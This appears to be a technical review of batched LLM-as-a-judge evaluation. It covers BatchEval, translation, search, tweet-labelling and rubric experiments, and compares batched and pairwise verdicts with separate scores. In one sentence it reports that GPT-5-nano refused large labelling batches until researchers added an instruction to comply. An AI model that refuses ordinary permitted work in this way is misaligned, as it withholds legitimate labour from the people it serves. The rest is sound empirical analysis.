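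Decimal scores added only 0.013. Yuan and colleagues give the example of two samples that people rated 2.2 and 1.8. A judge that sees each one alone may score both as 2, even with decimals available, because both are close to the description of a 2. If it sees them together, it can notice that one is better, and it needs decimals to express the difference. The gain may have been small because averaging over five rounds already turns whole numbers into fractions.

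The ranking result surprised the researchers, who had expected that ranking the samples first would make scoring easier, as it does for people. They suspected that GPT-4 was basing its scores on the ranking and neglecting the samples. To check, they deleted the ranking and the scores from its replies, kept the analyses, and asked it to score again. The correlation recovered to 0.751, almost exactly the default, so the ranking had caused the harm and the analyses were fine. Ranking also forces distinctions where there may be none. In the printed reply, GPT-4 described four conversations in identical words, and a ranking would have required it to put them in order.

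Batches of similar quality did worst. The first round was meant to sort the samples roughly, and later rounds to make finer distinctions among those with similar scores. The average Pearson correlation was lower than CloserLook's, and the Spearman correlation was lower by a wider margin. Most of the Pearson deficit came from overall quality, where the correlation was 0.722 against CloserLook's 0.778, though similar-quality batches did slightly better than CloserLook on engagingness and naturalness. The Spearman correlation was lower on four of the five criteria.

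Parducci's theory of human ratings predicts this kind of failure. A judge that sees ten good replies together may spread out its scores and mark the weakest reply too low. It may likewise mark the best of ten bad replies too high.

The correlations in this experiment cover samples from all the batches, so inconsistent scoring between batches lowers them. The experiment therefore doesn't show that grouping samples of similar quality is bad for telling close samples apart, which was the purpose of grouping them. A user who only wanted to order the samples within a batch might have got a better result.

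Yuan and colleagues chose the default by comparing variants on Topical-Chat, so its score there is probably slightly inflated. They give no error bars for the comparisons. The drop from mixed batches to similar ones is large and has a plausible cause, but a difference of 0.013 or even 0.024 could be partly due to chance.

### Measuring batch bias

To explain these differences, the researchers defined a measure called batch bias. For a batch B, it is:

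Bias(B) = |Σ sᵢᴮ − Σ s̄ᵢ| / |B|

Here sᵢᴮ is the score that sample i received in this batch, s̄ᵢ is its average score over all five rounds, and |B| is the number of samples in the batch. The measure shows how far the judge's scores for the batch as a whole were above or below its average scores for the same samples.

Suppose three samples score 2.6, 2.2 and 1.5 in one batch, and their five-round averages are 2.3, 2.0 and 1.4. The totals are 6.3 and 5.7, so the batch bias is 0.6/3 = 0.2, meaning the judge scored the batch about 0.2 points per sample too high. If the scores had been 2.8, 1.6 and 1.3, the total would have been 5.7 and the bias zero, even though the individual scores were off by +0.5, −0.4 and −0.1. Batch bias therefore estimates the shared shift in strictness described in the previous section and ignores errors that cancel out within a batch.

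Average bias was lowest for mixed batches, higher for random batches and highest for similar-quality batches. Correlation with human ratings decreased in the same order. This fits the idea that a judge scores more consistently when each batch resembles the whole collection.

The batch bias measure compares the judge's scores only with the judge's own average. If GPT-4 overrated long replies in every round, the average would contain the same error and the measure would not reveal it. The measure probably also understates the problem for batches of similar quality, because a good reply in that arrangement shares its batch with other good replies in four of the five rounds, which skews its average too.

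### Other datasets and other judges

The researchers then tried the default settings on three more datasets, which are a fairer test because they had not used them to choose between the variants. FED contains 125 conversations between people and dialogue systems, HANNA contains short stories, and QAGS tests whether summary sentences are factually consistent with a news article. The table compares BatchEval's average Pearson correlations, as printed in the paper, with those of the best competing method, excluding the version with worked examples.

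| Dataset | Best competitor | BatchEval | Relative gain | Cost compared with CloserLook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topical-Chat | 0.682 | 0.752 | 10% | 77% |
| FED | 0.703 | 0.750 | 7% | 40% |
| HANNA | 0.529 | 0.589 | 11% | 64% |
| QAGS | 0.599 | 0.682 | 14% | 75% |

The gains varied by criterion. On HANNA, BatchEval raised the correlation for a story's relevance to its prompt from 0.579 to 0.702, but the correlation for complexity rose only from 0.619 to 0.625. On the CNN half of QAGS, BatchEval had a higher Pearson correlation than G-Eval (0.785 against 0.631) but a lower Spearman correlation (0.643 against 0.685).

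Some of these datasets are small. With 125 conversations, a correlation of 0.70 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.60 to 0.78. The difference between the two methods is more certain than that interval suggests, because both scored the same conversations, but a single gain of a few hundredths isn't strong evidence. The case for BatchEval depends more on its higher average on each of the four datasets.

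On Topical-Chat, BatchEval did worse on understandability than on the other criteria. Yuan and colleagues suggest two reasons: the human ratings for it were less reliable, and judging it requires more reasoning. The first doesn't fit their data, because the human raters agreed even less about naturalness (0.486, against 0.510 for understandability) and BatchEval still scored 0.730 on it. The second is more plausible, since a judge has to work through the earlier conversation to decide whether a reply can be understood. Putting ten long conversations in one prompt may make that harder.

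The researchers also tried weaker judges on FED. With GPT-3.5-turbo, BatchEval raised the average correlation from 0.696 to 0.706 at half the cost. With Llama-2-70b, the average correlation rose from 0.593 to 0.626, but two thirds of that gain came from the overall rating, and the correlation for coherence fell slightly. Llama-2-13b benefited only with batches of two or three samples.

The team tested GPT-4 on FED with batch sizes of 1, 2, 5 and 10. As the batch grew, the correlation usually rose at first and then fell. It peaked at a slightly larger batch size when scores were averaged over five rounds than with a single round. Yuan and colleagues conjecture that a larger batch makes each score less accurate once the judge has too much to read, but makes averaging more useful because each sample is judged alongside a greater variety of others. They suggest that the gain from averaging outweighs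 the loss of accuracy up to a point.

### Checking the headline figures

The 10.5% figure is the average of the four relative gains in the table. It excludes CloserLook with worked examples, the strongest competitor on Topical-Chat with a score of 0.700. Including that method would reduce the average to 9.8%.

The averages for QAGS are also wrong, in both the preprint and the conference version. BatchEval's two Pearson correlations, 0.785 and 0.618, average 0.702, but the paper prints 0.682. It prints 0.498 for CloserLook, but the average should be 0.565. The 0.498 and 0.478 in CloserLook's average columns match its scores for empathy on HANNA, so someone probably copied them from the wrong table. G-Eval's average should be 0.595, not 0.599.

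These mistakes do little to weaken the main result. Correcting the QAGS averages increases BatchEval's lead over G-Eval, and with worked examples also included, the average gain is 10.9%.

The 64% cost figure is the average of the ratios in the last column of the table, which compare five rounds of BatchEval with 20 generations of CloserLook. The API charges for CloserLook's prompt only once, because one request returns all 20 replies, but it charges for five BatchEval prompts, because each round uses a new one. Even so, five replies cost much less to generate than 20.

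A user could also run CloserLook with five generations instead of 20. If the prompt accounts for a share p of the 20-generation cost, five generations would cost p + (1 − p)/4 of that total. This equals BatchEval's 64% when p is 0.52, so five generations of single-item judging would be cheaper than BatchEval if the prompt's share is less than about half.

Yuan and colleagues report that the baselines stop improving at about 20 generations, which suggests that the baselines would also be less accurate with five, though they don't say by how much. Their choice of 20 favors the baselines on accuracy and BatchEval on cost, so readers can't combine the two headline figures to estimate the effect of batching for a fixed number of rounds.

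The batch-size test comes closest to that comparison. At a batch size of 1, BatchEval becomes single-item judging with the same number of rounds, and the researchers write that the correlation rose a lot as the batch size increased. The five-round comparison is still somewhat unfair to single-item judging, because they used a low temperature of 0.2, which makes a model's replies to the same prompt very similar. Averaging five such scores gains little, while in larger batches each conversation is judged alongside different ones in each round. But the correlation for one round rose as well, which averaging can't explain. On this small dataset, at least, GPT-4 seems to have benefited from seeing other conversations.

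The paper reports no separate correlations for replies to the same conversation, so it is unclear how much of this would help someone choose between rival answers.

### Noise, uniform scores and attention

One of the paper's most striking results concerns damaged text. The researchers replaced 5% of the words with synonyms, deleted another 5%, and scored the samples again. CloserLook's average Pearson correlation fell by 0.109, from 0.703 to 0.594. BatchEval's fell by 0.003. (The table's caption attributes the results to HANNA, but its columns are the criteria for FED.)

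Yuan and colleagues explain this with a theorem from their earlier work, which links an evaluator's resistance to noise to how evenly it spreads its scores. Noise reorders scores more easily when they cluster together. If five samples score 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3, raising the lowest score by 0.25 doesn't change the ranking. If they score 1.9, 2, 2.1, 2.2 and 3, the same change lifts the lowest sample above two others.

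The paper measures the spread of scores with entropy, −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s), where p(s) is the share of samples with score s. More even scores have higher entropy. A judge that uses four scores equally often has an entropy of 2 bits, while one that gives one of the four to 70% of samples and each of the others to 10% has an entropy of 1.36 bits. The paper therefore contradicts itself when it describes BatchEval's scores as both more uniform and lower in entropy than CloserLook's. The mistake is in the wording, because the accompanying chart gives 3.15 for BatchEval and 3.02 for CloserLook. This error, too, appears in both the preprint and the conference version.

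A bigger problem for the explanation is that the entropies in the chart differ so little. Entropies of 3.02 and 3.15 correspond to using about 8.1 and 8.9 scores equally often, and it's hard to believe that this difference reduced the loss from 0.109 to 0.003. The human ratings had an entropy of only 2.76, so BatchEval's more uniform distribution was also less like the human one.

A simpler explanation may be that when every sample in the prompt has missing words, the judge can disregard the damage because all the samples share it. A judge given only one sample may treat the missing words as a fault in that text. Yuan and colleagues didn't test this. An experiment that damaged only some samples in each batch would help test it, since the judge could no longer treat the damage as normal.

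The evidence that BatchEval depends less on the wording of the prompt is weaker. When the researchers had GPT-4 rewrite the FED prompts, the Pearson correlation for a criterion changed by an average of 0.018 with CloserLook and 0.012 with BatchEval. The test compared only two prompts on four criteria, and the largest single change, 0.031 for coherence, occurred with BatchEval.

The researchers examined attention in Llama-2-70b to see how the model compares samples. Attention indicates how strongly a model draws on each earlier part of the text as it produces the next word. They plotted the first and last layers for a batch of three samples. While writing the scores, the model attended in the first layer to the analyses and scores it had already generated, and in the last layer to the criterion and the samples. The researchers interpret this as the model first taking in the range of quality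 and then comparing the samples.

This is weak evidence for a mechanism. It comes from two layers of one model, while nearly all the main results come from a different model, GPT-4. Attention also shows which text a model draws on, but not how the model uses it. A model could attend to a neighboring sample because it is comparing the two or because it is confusing them. A more direct test would be to replace one sample in a batch and record how the other samples' scores change.

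### BatchEval in other hands

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) independently tested BatchEval and other judging methods on software tasks in *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* They collected 150 responses for each of three tasks: translating code into another programming language, generating code from a description, and summarizing code in words. Two experts in the programming languages rated every response from 1 to 5. The researchers ran BatchEval with its published settings of ten samples per batch and five rounds, but used a newer judge, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

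Their control was a single call to GPT-4o for each response. They also ran G-Eval, which scores each response on its own 20 times and averages the results. The Pearson correlations with the human ratings were:

| Method | Judge | Code translation | Code generation | Code summarization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One single-item call | GPT-4o | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| G-Eval, 20 single-item scores | GPT-4o | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.26 |
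| BatchEval, five rounds | GPT-4o | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.22 |
| One single-item call | DeepSeek-V2.5 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.18 |

BatchEval had the highest correlation of any method on code translation, but its lead over one plain call was only 0.02. On code generation, its correlation was 0.06 higher than the plain call's but no better than that of G-Eval, which doesn't batch. For summaries it made no useful difference, and every judge did badly. Wang and colleagues think the judges gave high scores to long step-by-step explanations when the task called for a short description. Showing a judge ten samples together won't correct this kind of mistake.

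Wang and colleagues call the improvements marginal and point out that BatchEval's five rounds use more tokens than a single call. This is consistent with the original cost figure, since the original study found BatchEval cheaper than 20 generations, not cheaper than one call.

Even the gain in code generation may not be due to batching, because BatchEval scored every response five times and the control scored it once. G-Eval's result suggests that repetition alone could account for the improvement, although the two methods differ in other ways. For example, G-Eval asks for the score before any explanation. A control that scored each response five times, with one response per prompt, would have separated the effect of batching from that of repeated scoring.

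The same pattern appeared when the researchers adapted the methods to pairwise comparison, in which GPT-4o chose the better of two responses or declared a tie. BatchEval raised accuracy from 57% to 65% for code translation, from 49% to 53% for generation and from 25% to 36% for summaries. G-Eval, which doesn't use batching, reached 65%, 55% and 34% on the same tasks. Random guessing among the three options would score 33%.

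The gains in individual scoring were smaller here than in the original paper. The reason is unclear because the judge was newer, the samples were code instead of conversations and stories, and the control was different. GPT-4o may have needed less help with the scale, but no one has tested this by running both judges on both kinds of material.

According to Slator's *How to Balance Cost and Quality in AI Translation Evaluation*, a translation evaluation study called BatchGEMBA found that quality declined as batches grew, the opposite of Yuan and colleagues' result. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) tested a different kind of batch, with several rubric criteria in one prompt instead of several samples. Accuracy fell in seven of eight settings, and the smaller of the two judges, Qwen2.5-3B, became more likely to mark a criterion as satisfied. This study didn't test BatchEval,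 but it shows that a weak judge can become more lenient when it makes more decisions at once.

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) uses joint scoring to train a model, without human labels, to find the first mistake in a mathematical solution. The researchers string together several solutions, mark each step as correct or incorrect, and measure the probability Qwen2.5-14B assigns to those marks. They then train a model to choose marks that get a high joint score. On four sets of problems, the trained model did better than the original Qwen model judging each solution separately. Its F1 score, which combines accuracy on flawed and on correct solutions, was 58.3 against 49.8 on the easiest set and 39.8 against 26.6 on the hardest. Some of that gain may come from the training itself, since the paper compares a trained model with an untrained one.

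Joint scoring also introduced a new error, because each solution's score depends on the earlier solutions and their marks, which act as examples. The joint score could become very high when the first mistake was marked at the same step in every solution in the batch, regardless of where the real mistakes were. The researchers had to add a correction to stop repeated answers from raising the score.

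## Experiments that vary the number of samples scored per prompt

On the 125 conversations in FED, Yuan and colleagues found that GPT-4's agreement with human raters usually rose and then fell as the batch grew. Other researchers have since run experiments that change only the number of samples in the prompt, and their results vary widely. In one experiment, adding one more sample almost halved the judge's correlation with human ratings. In another, most judges labeled 100 texts at once about as accurately as one at a time.

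### Translation errors

The worst results come from machine translation. *BatchGEMBA* (Larionov and Eger, 2025) adapted GEMBA-MQM, a prompt that asks a judge to find and classify each error in a translation. The translation's score depends on those errors. The prompt includes long instructions and three worked examples, which a user normally resends with every translation.

In the batched version, the worked examples form a small batch, followed by their evaluations in JSON. The judge then receives the new translations, each with its source text, and evaluates them in the same format. The table gives Pearson correlations with human ratings on data from WMT's 2023 competition for evaluation metrics.

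| Judge | 1 per prompt | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.613 | 0.340 | 0.384 | 0.269 | 0.015 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.455 | 0.342 | 0.322 | 0.342 | 0.304 |
| Phi-4 | 0.349 | 0.150 | 0.165 | 0.179 | 0.148 |
| Mistral Small | 0.271 | 0.075 | 0.078 | 0.039 | 0.014 |
| Command R7B | 0.233 | 0.105 | 0.107 | 0.084 | 0.055 |

According to the paper's table, GPT-4o's correlation dropped 44.6% at a batch size of 2, and at 4 it was 37% below its starting point. The abstract incorrectly reports the 44.6% drop at a batch size of 4.

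GPT-4o-mini's performance fell much less than GPT-4o's, but the two rows cover different data. To save money, Larionov and Eger ran GPT-4o only on English–German, where each sample is a whole paragraph. The other judges also evaluated translations from Hebrew and Chinese. The longer texts may therefore explain some of GPT-4o's sharp drop.

For all five judges, the largest loss came when a second translation was added to the prompt. This suggests that the judges had trouble keeping even two translations separate, or that something about the batched prompt interfered with their scoring. If the amount of text were the main problem, the loss should have built up as the batch grew.

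Malformed output doesn't explain the losses. With 16 translations per prompt, software failed to read only 0.2% of GPT-4o's evaluations, yet GPT-4o's scores had almost no relation to the human ratings. Command R7B produced far more unreadable output with one translation per prompt (16.7%) than with several (0.1%). GPT-4o may have attached errors to the wrong translations. Software could still read a list shifted by one place, but its scores would be nearly useless. Larionov and Eger didn't test this. A simple test would be to plant one badly garbled translation in each batch and check which translation received the errors.

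They tested whether a shorter prompt helps. They trained a small model to delete words from a batch while keeping the parts that contain errors, then trained it further to produce shortened batches that led a judge to give more human-like scores. This compression raised GPT-4o's correlation from 0.340 to 0.498 at a batch size of 2 and from 0.384 to 0.548 at 4. But it lowered the correlation from 0.269 to 0.189 at 8, and at 16 the correlation was still close to zero. Compression did not consistently help the other judges.

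Larionov and Eger suggest that compression removes redundant text that would otherwise distract the judge. That may be right, but at batch sizes of 2 and 4, compression reduced GPT-4o's total token use by only about 7%, which seems too little to explain such a large recovery. The paper gives one correlation per setting with no error bars, so GPT-4o's results may vary a lot from run to run.

### Search passages

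Korikov and colleagues asked for much less output, just one label from 0 to 3 for each passage. They used three judges (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Amazon Nova Pro) and three search datasets. TREC DL-19 and TREC Covid are public. The third, Legal Search, contains 100 queries over a company's private legal documents, which the judges are unlikely to have seen in training. For each query, a search engine supplied an ordered list of 30 or 90 candidate passages.

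The researchers scored every passage between one and 15 times and averaged the scores. They also varied how the passages went into batches. Suppose there are six passages, numbered in the search engine's order, and each batch holds three:

- **Initial order.** The batches are 1, 2, 3 and 4, 5, 6 in every round, so the judge receives identical prompts each time.
- **Batched, then shuffled.** The same passages stay together, but their order changes. One round might use 3, 1, 2 and 5, 6, 4.
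- **Shuffled, then batched.** The program shuffles the whole list before dividing it. One round might use 5, 1, 4 and 3, 6, 2, so both the order and the companions change.

The table shows NDCG@10, in percent, for lists of 90 passages. The last two columns show averages over all three judges and all three datasets.

| Arrangement | GPT-4o, Legal Search: 1 score | 15 scores | All judges and datasets: 1 score | 15 scores |
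|---|---|---|---|---|
| One passage per prompt | 44.9 | 46.8 | 63.2 | 65.3 |
| Batches of 30, initial order | 43.6 | 47.1 | 62.0 | 63.9 |
| Batches of 30, batched then shuffled | 40.4 | 50.6 | 60.7 | 67.0 |
| Batches of 30, shuffled then batched | 43.8 | 51.3 | 61.8 | 68.4 |
| One batch of 90, initial order | 43.5 | 48.5 | 59.0 | 63.0 |
| One batch of 90, shuffled | 29.0 | 45.1 | 47.9 | 60.3 |

With one score per passage, batching gained little or nothing. Shuffled batches of 30 did better than single-item judging in four of the nine combinations of judge and dataset and worse in the other five. With 15 scores per passage, they did better in eight. The exception was Claude 3 Sonnet on Legal Search, where single-item judging scored 43.5% and batching scored 41.3%. Batching did help Sonnet separate relevant passages from irrelevant ones on the same lists (an AUC-PR of 27% against 20%), but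 it didn't improve the top ten places.

These results are better evidence than BatchEval's correlations of how well a judge compares rival samples. NDCG measures the order of passages that answer the same query, so a judge can't raise its score by learning which queries are easy.

Korikov and colleagues conclude that batching amplifies the benefit of repeated judging, but their table suggests that this depends on shuffling the passages. Repeating an identical prompt 15 times added about two points, whether the prompt contained one passage or 30. Repeating it with the passages in a new order each time added more than six points. Without shuffling, batches of 30 still performed worse than single-item judging after 15 rounds.

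This fits the earlier arithmetic on averaging. If a judge favors whichever passage comes first, shuffling gives that advantage to different passages in different rounds, so the errors partly cancel out. Averaging also breaks ties if the judge's scores vary between rounds, because a single judgment can take only four values, while the mean of 15 can take 46.

Changing companions as well as order added another 1.4 points. Varied companions may have helped, as Yuan and colleagues predicted, but the gain could also come from avoiding batches of similar quality, which gave BatchEval its worst results. When the program divides the list before shuffling, the search engine's top 30 candidates always share a batch, and so do its bottom 30. Shuffling the whole list first avoids this.

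The comparison isn't entirely fair to single-item judging, which has no sample order to shuffle. The researchers repeated the same single-item prompt in each round, but rewording its instructions might also have produced some useful variation.

### Position in a large batch

Batches of 90 did worse because the judges became worse at telling relevant passages from irrelevant ones. Korikov and colleagues shuffled each list 15 times and plotted the average scores of relevant and irrelevant passages at each position. In batches of 30, relevant passages scored clearly higher throughout. In batches of 90, the two averages were nearly equal towards the end. GPT-4o also separated the two kinds of passage poorly in the middle. The longest batch, at roughly 24,000 words, was well within all three models' context limits.

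When the passages stayed in the search engine's order, the judges had different biases. GPT-4o's scores in one large batch stayed close to its single-item scores but were slightly higher at both ends. Sonnet and Nova Pro scored almost everything after the first few passages much lower than they did in single-item judging. Dividing the list into fixed batches made the scores jump at the start of each batch, so passage 31 could outscore passage 30 just because it came first in its batch.

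The search engine's order can also hide a judge's weakness. The most promising passages come first, so a judge that favors early passages benefits from the search engine's ranking. When GPT-4o scored all 90 legal passages once, shuffling them reduced its NDCG@10 from 43.5% to 29.0%, which is below the 37.2% for the search engine's own ranking.

Shuffling hurt listwise ranking far more than batch scoring. With 30 legal passages in the search engine's order, GPT-4o scored 46.2% with listwise ranking and 46.1% with batch scoring. After shuffling, listwise ranking dropped to 13.9% and batch scoring to 44.5%. In listwise ranking, the models often returned the same positions, such as third, twelfth and thirteenth, whatever the passages said. This may be a fault of that particular listwise prompt, but asking for a score for each passage seems to have made these judges read the passages.

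### Short texts and simple labels

Social scientists use language models to sort large numbers of texts into categories. The model applies a definition to each text and returns a label, much as it does when judging AI output. In *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026) had models label 3,962 tweets about content moderation, with 1 to 1,000 tweets per prompt. Trained assistants had labeled the tweets for relevance, topic, stance on a US internet law, and whether they presented moderation as a problem or a solution.

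Six of the eight models lost less than two percentage points of accuracy when the batch size rose from 1 to 100 tweets. Claude Haiku 4.5 never lost more than 1.1 points, even with 1,000 tweets in the prompt. At that size, the Google and Alibaba models lost three or four points. For comparison, the two human labelers disagreed on 6% to 21% of tweets, depending on the question.

OpenAI's small reasoning models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, lost 27 to 36 points at batch sizes of 250 and above. GPT-5-nano began to decline at a batch size of 5. Unlike in the translation experiment, many of the large batches produced unreadable output. The experiment can't show whether reasoning caused the losses. Pipal and colleagues turned reasoning off in the other six models, but the two OpenAI models also ran at a higher temperature, which makes output more random, and GPT-5-nano sometimes refused large batches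 until the researchers added an instruction to comply.

The effect also depended on the question. Relevance suffered most, with most models losing five to nine points at a batch size of 1,000. For topic, which had six categories, several models became more accurate in larger batches. Pipal and colleagues suggest that seeing many tweets together helps the model identify the boundaries between topics. That is plausible, but only 611 tweets had topic labels, so a run at the largest batch sizes took only one or two prompts. The researchers also used the same shuffled order throughout, so a lucky order could explain some of the gain.

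*Navigating the Prompt Space* (Gunes, Florczak and Yildirim, 2026) provides a better test of whether neighboring samples supply missing information, because it varied both the batch size and the information in the instructions. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash labeled survey answers about the country's most important problem as emotional or neutral. Some prompts gave only the two labels. Others added a definition of each label, a few labeled examples, a hint that about 75% of answers were neutral, or some combination of these. The table shows accuracy in percent.

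| Instructions | Gemini: 1 per prompt | 10 | 300 | GPT-4o: 1 per prompt | 10 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 48.6 | 74.9 | 87.7 | 72.4 | 76.8 | 81.3 |
| Labels and definitions | 71.1 | 84.9 | 86.8 | 88.1 | 83.1 | 78.0 |
| Labels and examples | 75.2 | 83.6 | 88.2 | 89.3 | 85.9 | 87.4 |
| Definitions, examples and hint | 88.8 | 90.8 | 85.4 | 88.6 | 86.3 | 87.7 |

When the prompt gave only the labels, both models improved greatly as the batch grew. At the smallest batch size, Gemini scored below the roughly 75% that a program would get by always answering "neutral". With full instructions, Gemini did slightly better at a batch size of 10 and worse at 300, while GPT-4o did slightly better with one answer per prompt. Batching raised GPT-4o's score by nine points when the prompt gave only the labels, but lowered it by ten points when the prompt added definitions without the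 other instructions.

This resembles Hsee's experiment with CD players, in which telling people the range of distortion in one sentence had much the same effect as showing them a second player. Other samples in the prompt are most useful when the instructions don't make clear how to score.

When Gemini had definitions, increasing the batch size from 1 to 300 raised its accuracy from 71.1% to 86.8%, but it also made Gemini miss more emotional answers. Judging one answer at a time, Gemini found 94% of the emotional answers, but only 45% of its "emotional" labels were correct. At a batch size of 300, 84% of those labels were correct, but it found only 55% of the emotional answers. Seeing other answers made Gemini use the label much less often, which raised accuracy because neutral answers are so common. Single-item judging would have been better for a researcher trying to find every emotional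 answer.

The pattern was weaker on a second task, sorting the titles of US congressional bills into policy topics. GPT-4o was more accurate with ten titles per prompt than with one in all eight versions of the instructions, but never by more than 2.1 points. Gemini was more accurate with ten in only one version. Even with 1,000 titles per prompt, accuracy usually stayed within about two points of the single-title result. But in the version with definitions alone, Gemini dropped from 75.2% to 63.6%, so a batch size that is safe with one set of instructions may not be safe with another.

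### Why counting collapses sooner

In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026), Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados report a much steeper decline. They gave 16 models between 2 and 2,000 simple items, such as movie reviews, and asked for a total, such as the number of positive reviews. Performance fell slightly as the number of items rose to somewhere between 20 and 100, then collapsed. With 2,000 items, every model got the total right less than 20% of the time. The models included Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which are newer than most of the judges in batching experiments.

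This is consistent with the results for tweets, because Chen and colleagues used far stricter scoring, counting an answer as correct only if the total was exactly right. A model that classifies each review with 99% accuracy has an 82% chance of making no mistakes among 20 reviews and a 37% chance among 100. Some mistakes cancel out in the total, but a model can still get the total wrong while labeling nearly every review correctly.

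To make sure the items were easy, the researchers kept only those that every model answered correctly when given one at a time, so the experiment also couldn't show a benefit from batching. When they asked for a label for each item before the total, the models made mistakes in both the labels and the counting. At 2,000 items, nearly 30% of the outputs were unreadable.

Chen and colleagues also found that the number of items affected performance more than prompt length did. This suggests that performance depends on the number of separate decisions as well as the amount of text to read.

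### Several criteria for one response

A judge can also make many decisions about a single sample. Users often check a response against a list of criteria, and putting the whole list in one prompt saves calls, as batching samples does. But this has the drawback of extra decisions per prompt without the possible benefit of comparing responses.

The results are mostly negative. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* reports that accuracy dropped in seven of eight settings, which covered two judges, two models that wrote the responses, and two subjects, medicine and science. The researchers had no human labels, so they measured accuracy as agreement with a majority vote of three stronger models. The smaller judge grew more lenient as it moved through the list, especially in about the first two thirds. The larger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, changed much less.

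Putting all the criteria in one prompt also made the judges less consistent when they repeated a judgment, again in seven of eight settings. And it produced more ties between responses to the same question, which makes the scores less useful for choosing among the responses.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used human labels and newer judges, including Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1. The judges checked criteria for research reports, which averaged about 7,000 tokens, and for complete records of an AI agent's work on a coding task, which averaged about 49,000. For the reports, putting several criteria in one prompt made only small differences, in both directions. For the coding records, all six judges did worse with four or five criteria per prompt, often by more than ten points.

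Peng and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of making several decisions when the evidence is spread across a long record of edits, failures and repairs. But the coding records differ from the reports in more than length, and the researchers didn't vary length on its own.

Pipal and colleagues controlled for prompt length, though with short texts. They put 25 tweets in each prompt and asked for up to 25 labels per tweet. With ten labels per tweet, every model except GPT-5-nano stayed within 2.2 points of its accuracy with one label. With 25 labels, seven models lost between 1.6 and 6.1 points, and GPT-5-nano lost 15.5. The researchers then replaced the questions for all but four labels with background text of the same length. Accuracy returned to its four-label level, so the extra questions caused the losses, not the longer prompt.

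### Why the results disagree

The experiments on batches of samples differ in several ways at once:

| Experiment | Output for each sample | Same input for all samples? | Effect of a larger batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, conversations | Short analysis and score | No | Gain, then decline |
| Larionov and Eger, translations | List of classified errors | No | Large loss at 2 |
| Korikov and colleagues, passages | One label | Yes | Little change at 30, or a gain with shuffled repeats |
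| Pipal and colleagues, tweets | One label | No | Little change up to 100 for six of eight models |
| Gunes and colleagues, survey answers | One label | No | Large gain with sparse instructions, mixed with fuller ones |

The choice of judge matters. Pipal and colleagues gave eight models the same prompts, and at any batch size the gap between the best and worst models was larger than the effect of batch size on any one model. But differences between models can't fully explain why the experiments disagree, because three of them used GPT-4o. Its correlation fell to nearly zero with 16 translations per prompt, yet it labeled 30 passages or 1,000 bill titles per prompt without much loss. Length doesn't obviously explain this either, since 30 of the TREC Covid passages come to about 8,000 words.

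The most plausible remaining cause is the difference in the output each task required. GPT-4o only had to write one digit in the right place to label a passage, but to evaluate a translation it had to find an unknown number of errors, classify them and assign them all to the right text. No one has tested this explanation by giving a judge the same batch of translations and asking for a single score per translation in one condition and a list of errors in the other. Long output can't be the whole problem, because GPT-4 wrote an analysis of each conversation in BatchEval and still benefited from larger batches. The batched translation prompt may also have a fault that different wording would fix.

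Experiments directly support two explanations. Korikov and colleagues varied the number of repeats and the shuffling separately, and found that batches of 30 outperformed single-item judging only with both repeats and shuffling. Gunes and colleagues varied the instructions and found that batching helps most when the judge has little other guidance. Larionov and Eger scored each translation once, so shuffled repeats might have recovered some of their loss. Repeats probably would not have helped much with the batch of 16, because its scores contained almost no signal to average.

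No one has tested directly whether it matters that the samples in a batch share an input. Korikov and colleagues' passages all answered the same query, but the tweets had no common input, and most models handled them as well in batches as one at a time. A direct test would take several answers to each of many questions and batch them first with answers to the same question, then with answers to different questions. It would compare how often the judge picks the best answer to each question under the two arrangements.

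The experiments also lag behind current models. The newest judges date from the spring of 2026, and they counted items or checked criteria. The newest evidence on batches where each sample receives a score or label comes from the smaller, cheaper models that labeled the tweets. Stronger judges may handle larger batches, but GPT-4o's collapse on translations is a reason to test them on the actual task first.

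## Experiments that compare relative verdicts with separate scores

To choose between answers, a user can score each one in its own prompt and keep the highest-scoring, or show the judge all of them and ask which is best. Several experiments have tried both methods on the same answers. Comparison usually does better on ordinary answers and worse on answers written to look better than they are. Its largest advantages were over separate scores that often tied, and there are other ways to break a tie.

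### How much of the possible gain a judge recovers

In the Chatbot Arena experiment described earlier, GPT-5's separate scores often tied and were poor at identifying the best answer to a prompt. Landesberg then showed GPT-5 a total of 7,000 pairs of answers, one pair at a time, and asked it to pick the better answer or call a tie.

The main measure in this test is recovery, the share of the possible gain over random choice that the judge achieves:

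recovery = (judge − random) / (best − random)

The terms are the average quality of the answers the judge picks, of answers picked at random, and of the best answer to each prompt. Suppose there are three pairs of answers, with qualities of 0.9 and 0.5, 0.8 and 0.6, and 0.7 and 0.6. Random picks average 0.683 and perfect picks average 0.8. The judge picks the better answer in the first pair, ties the second and picks the worse answer in the third. If the user breaks the tie with a coin flip, the expected qualities are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, which average 0.733. Recovery is 0.05/0.117, or 43%, even though the judge was right about only one pair, because that pair had the largest difference in quality.

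| Result for GPT-5 | Separate scores | Pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Correct when not tied | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Correct, counting a tie as half | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Recovery | 21.1% | 61.2% |

A tie counts as half correct, the same credit a coin toss would earn on average, so breaking ties improves accuracy only if more than half of them are broken correctly. In 3,662 pairs, the separate scores tied although the reference scores favored one answer. When GPT-5 saw both answers together, it gave a verdict 97.9% of the time and was right 78.5% of the time. With about 60% of pairs tied, the rise from 50% to 78.5% explains roughly 17 of the 20 points of extra accuracy. The other three points come from pairs that the separate scores had not tied.

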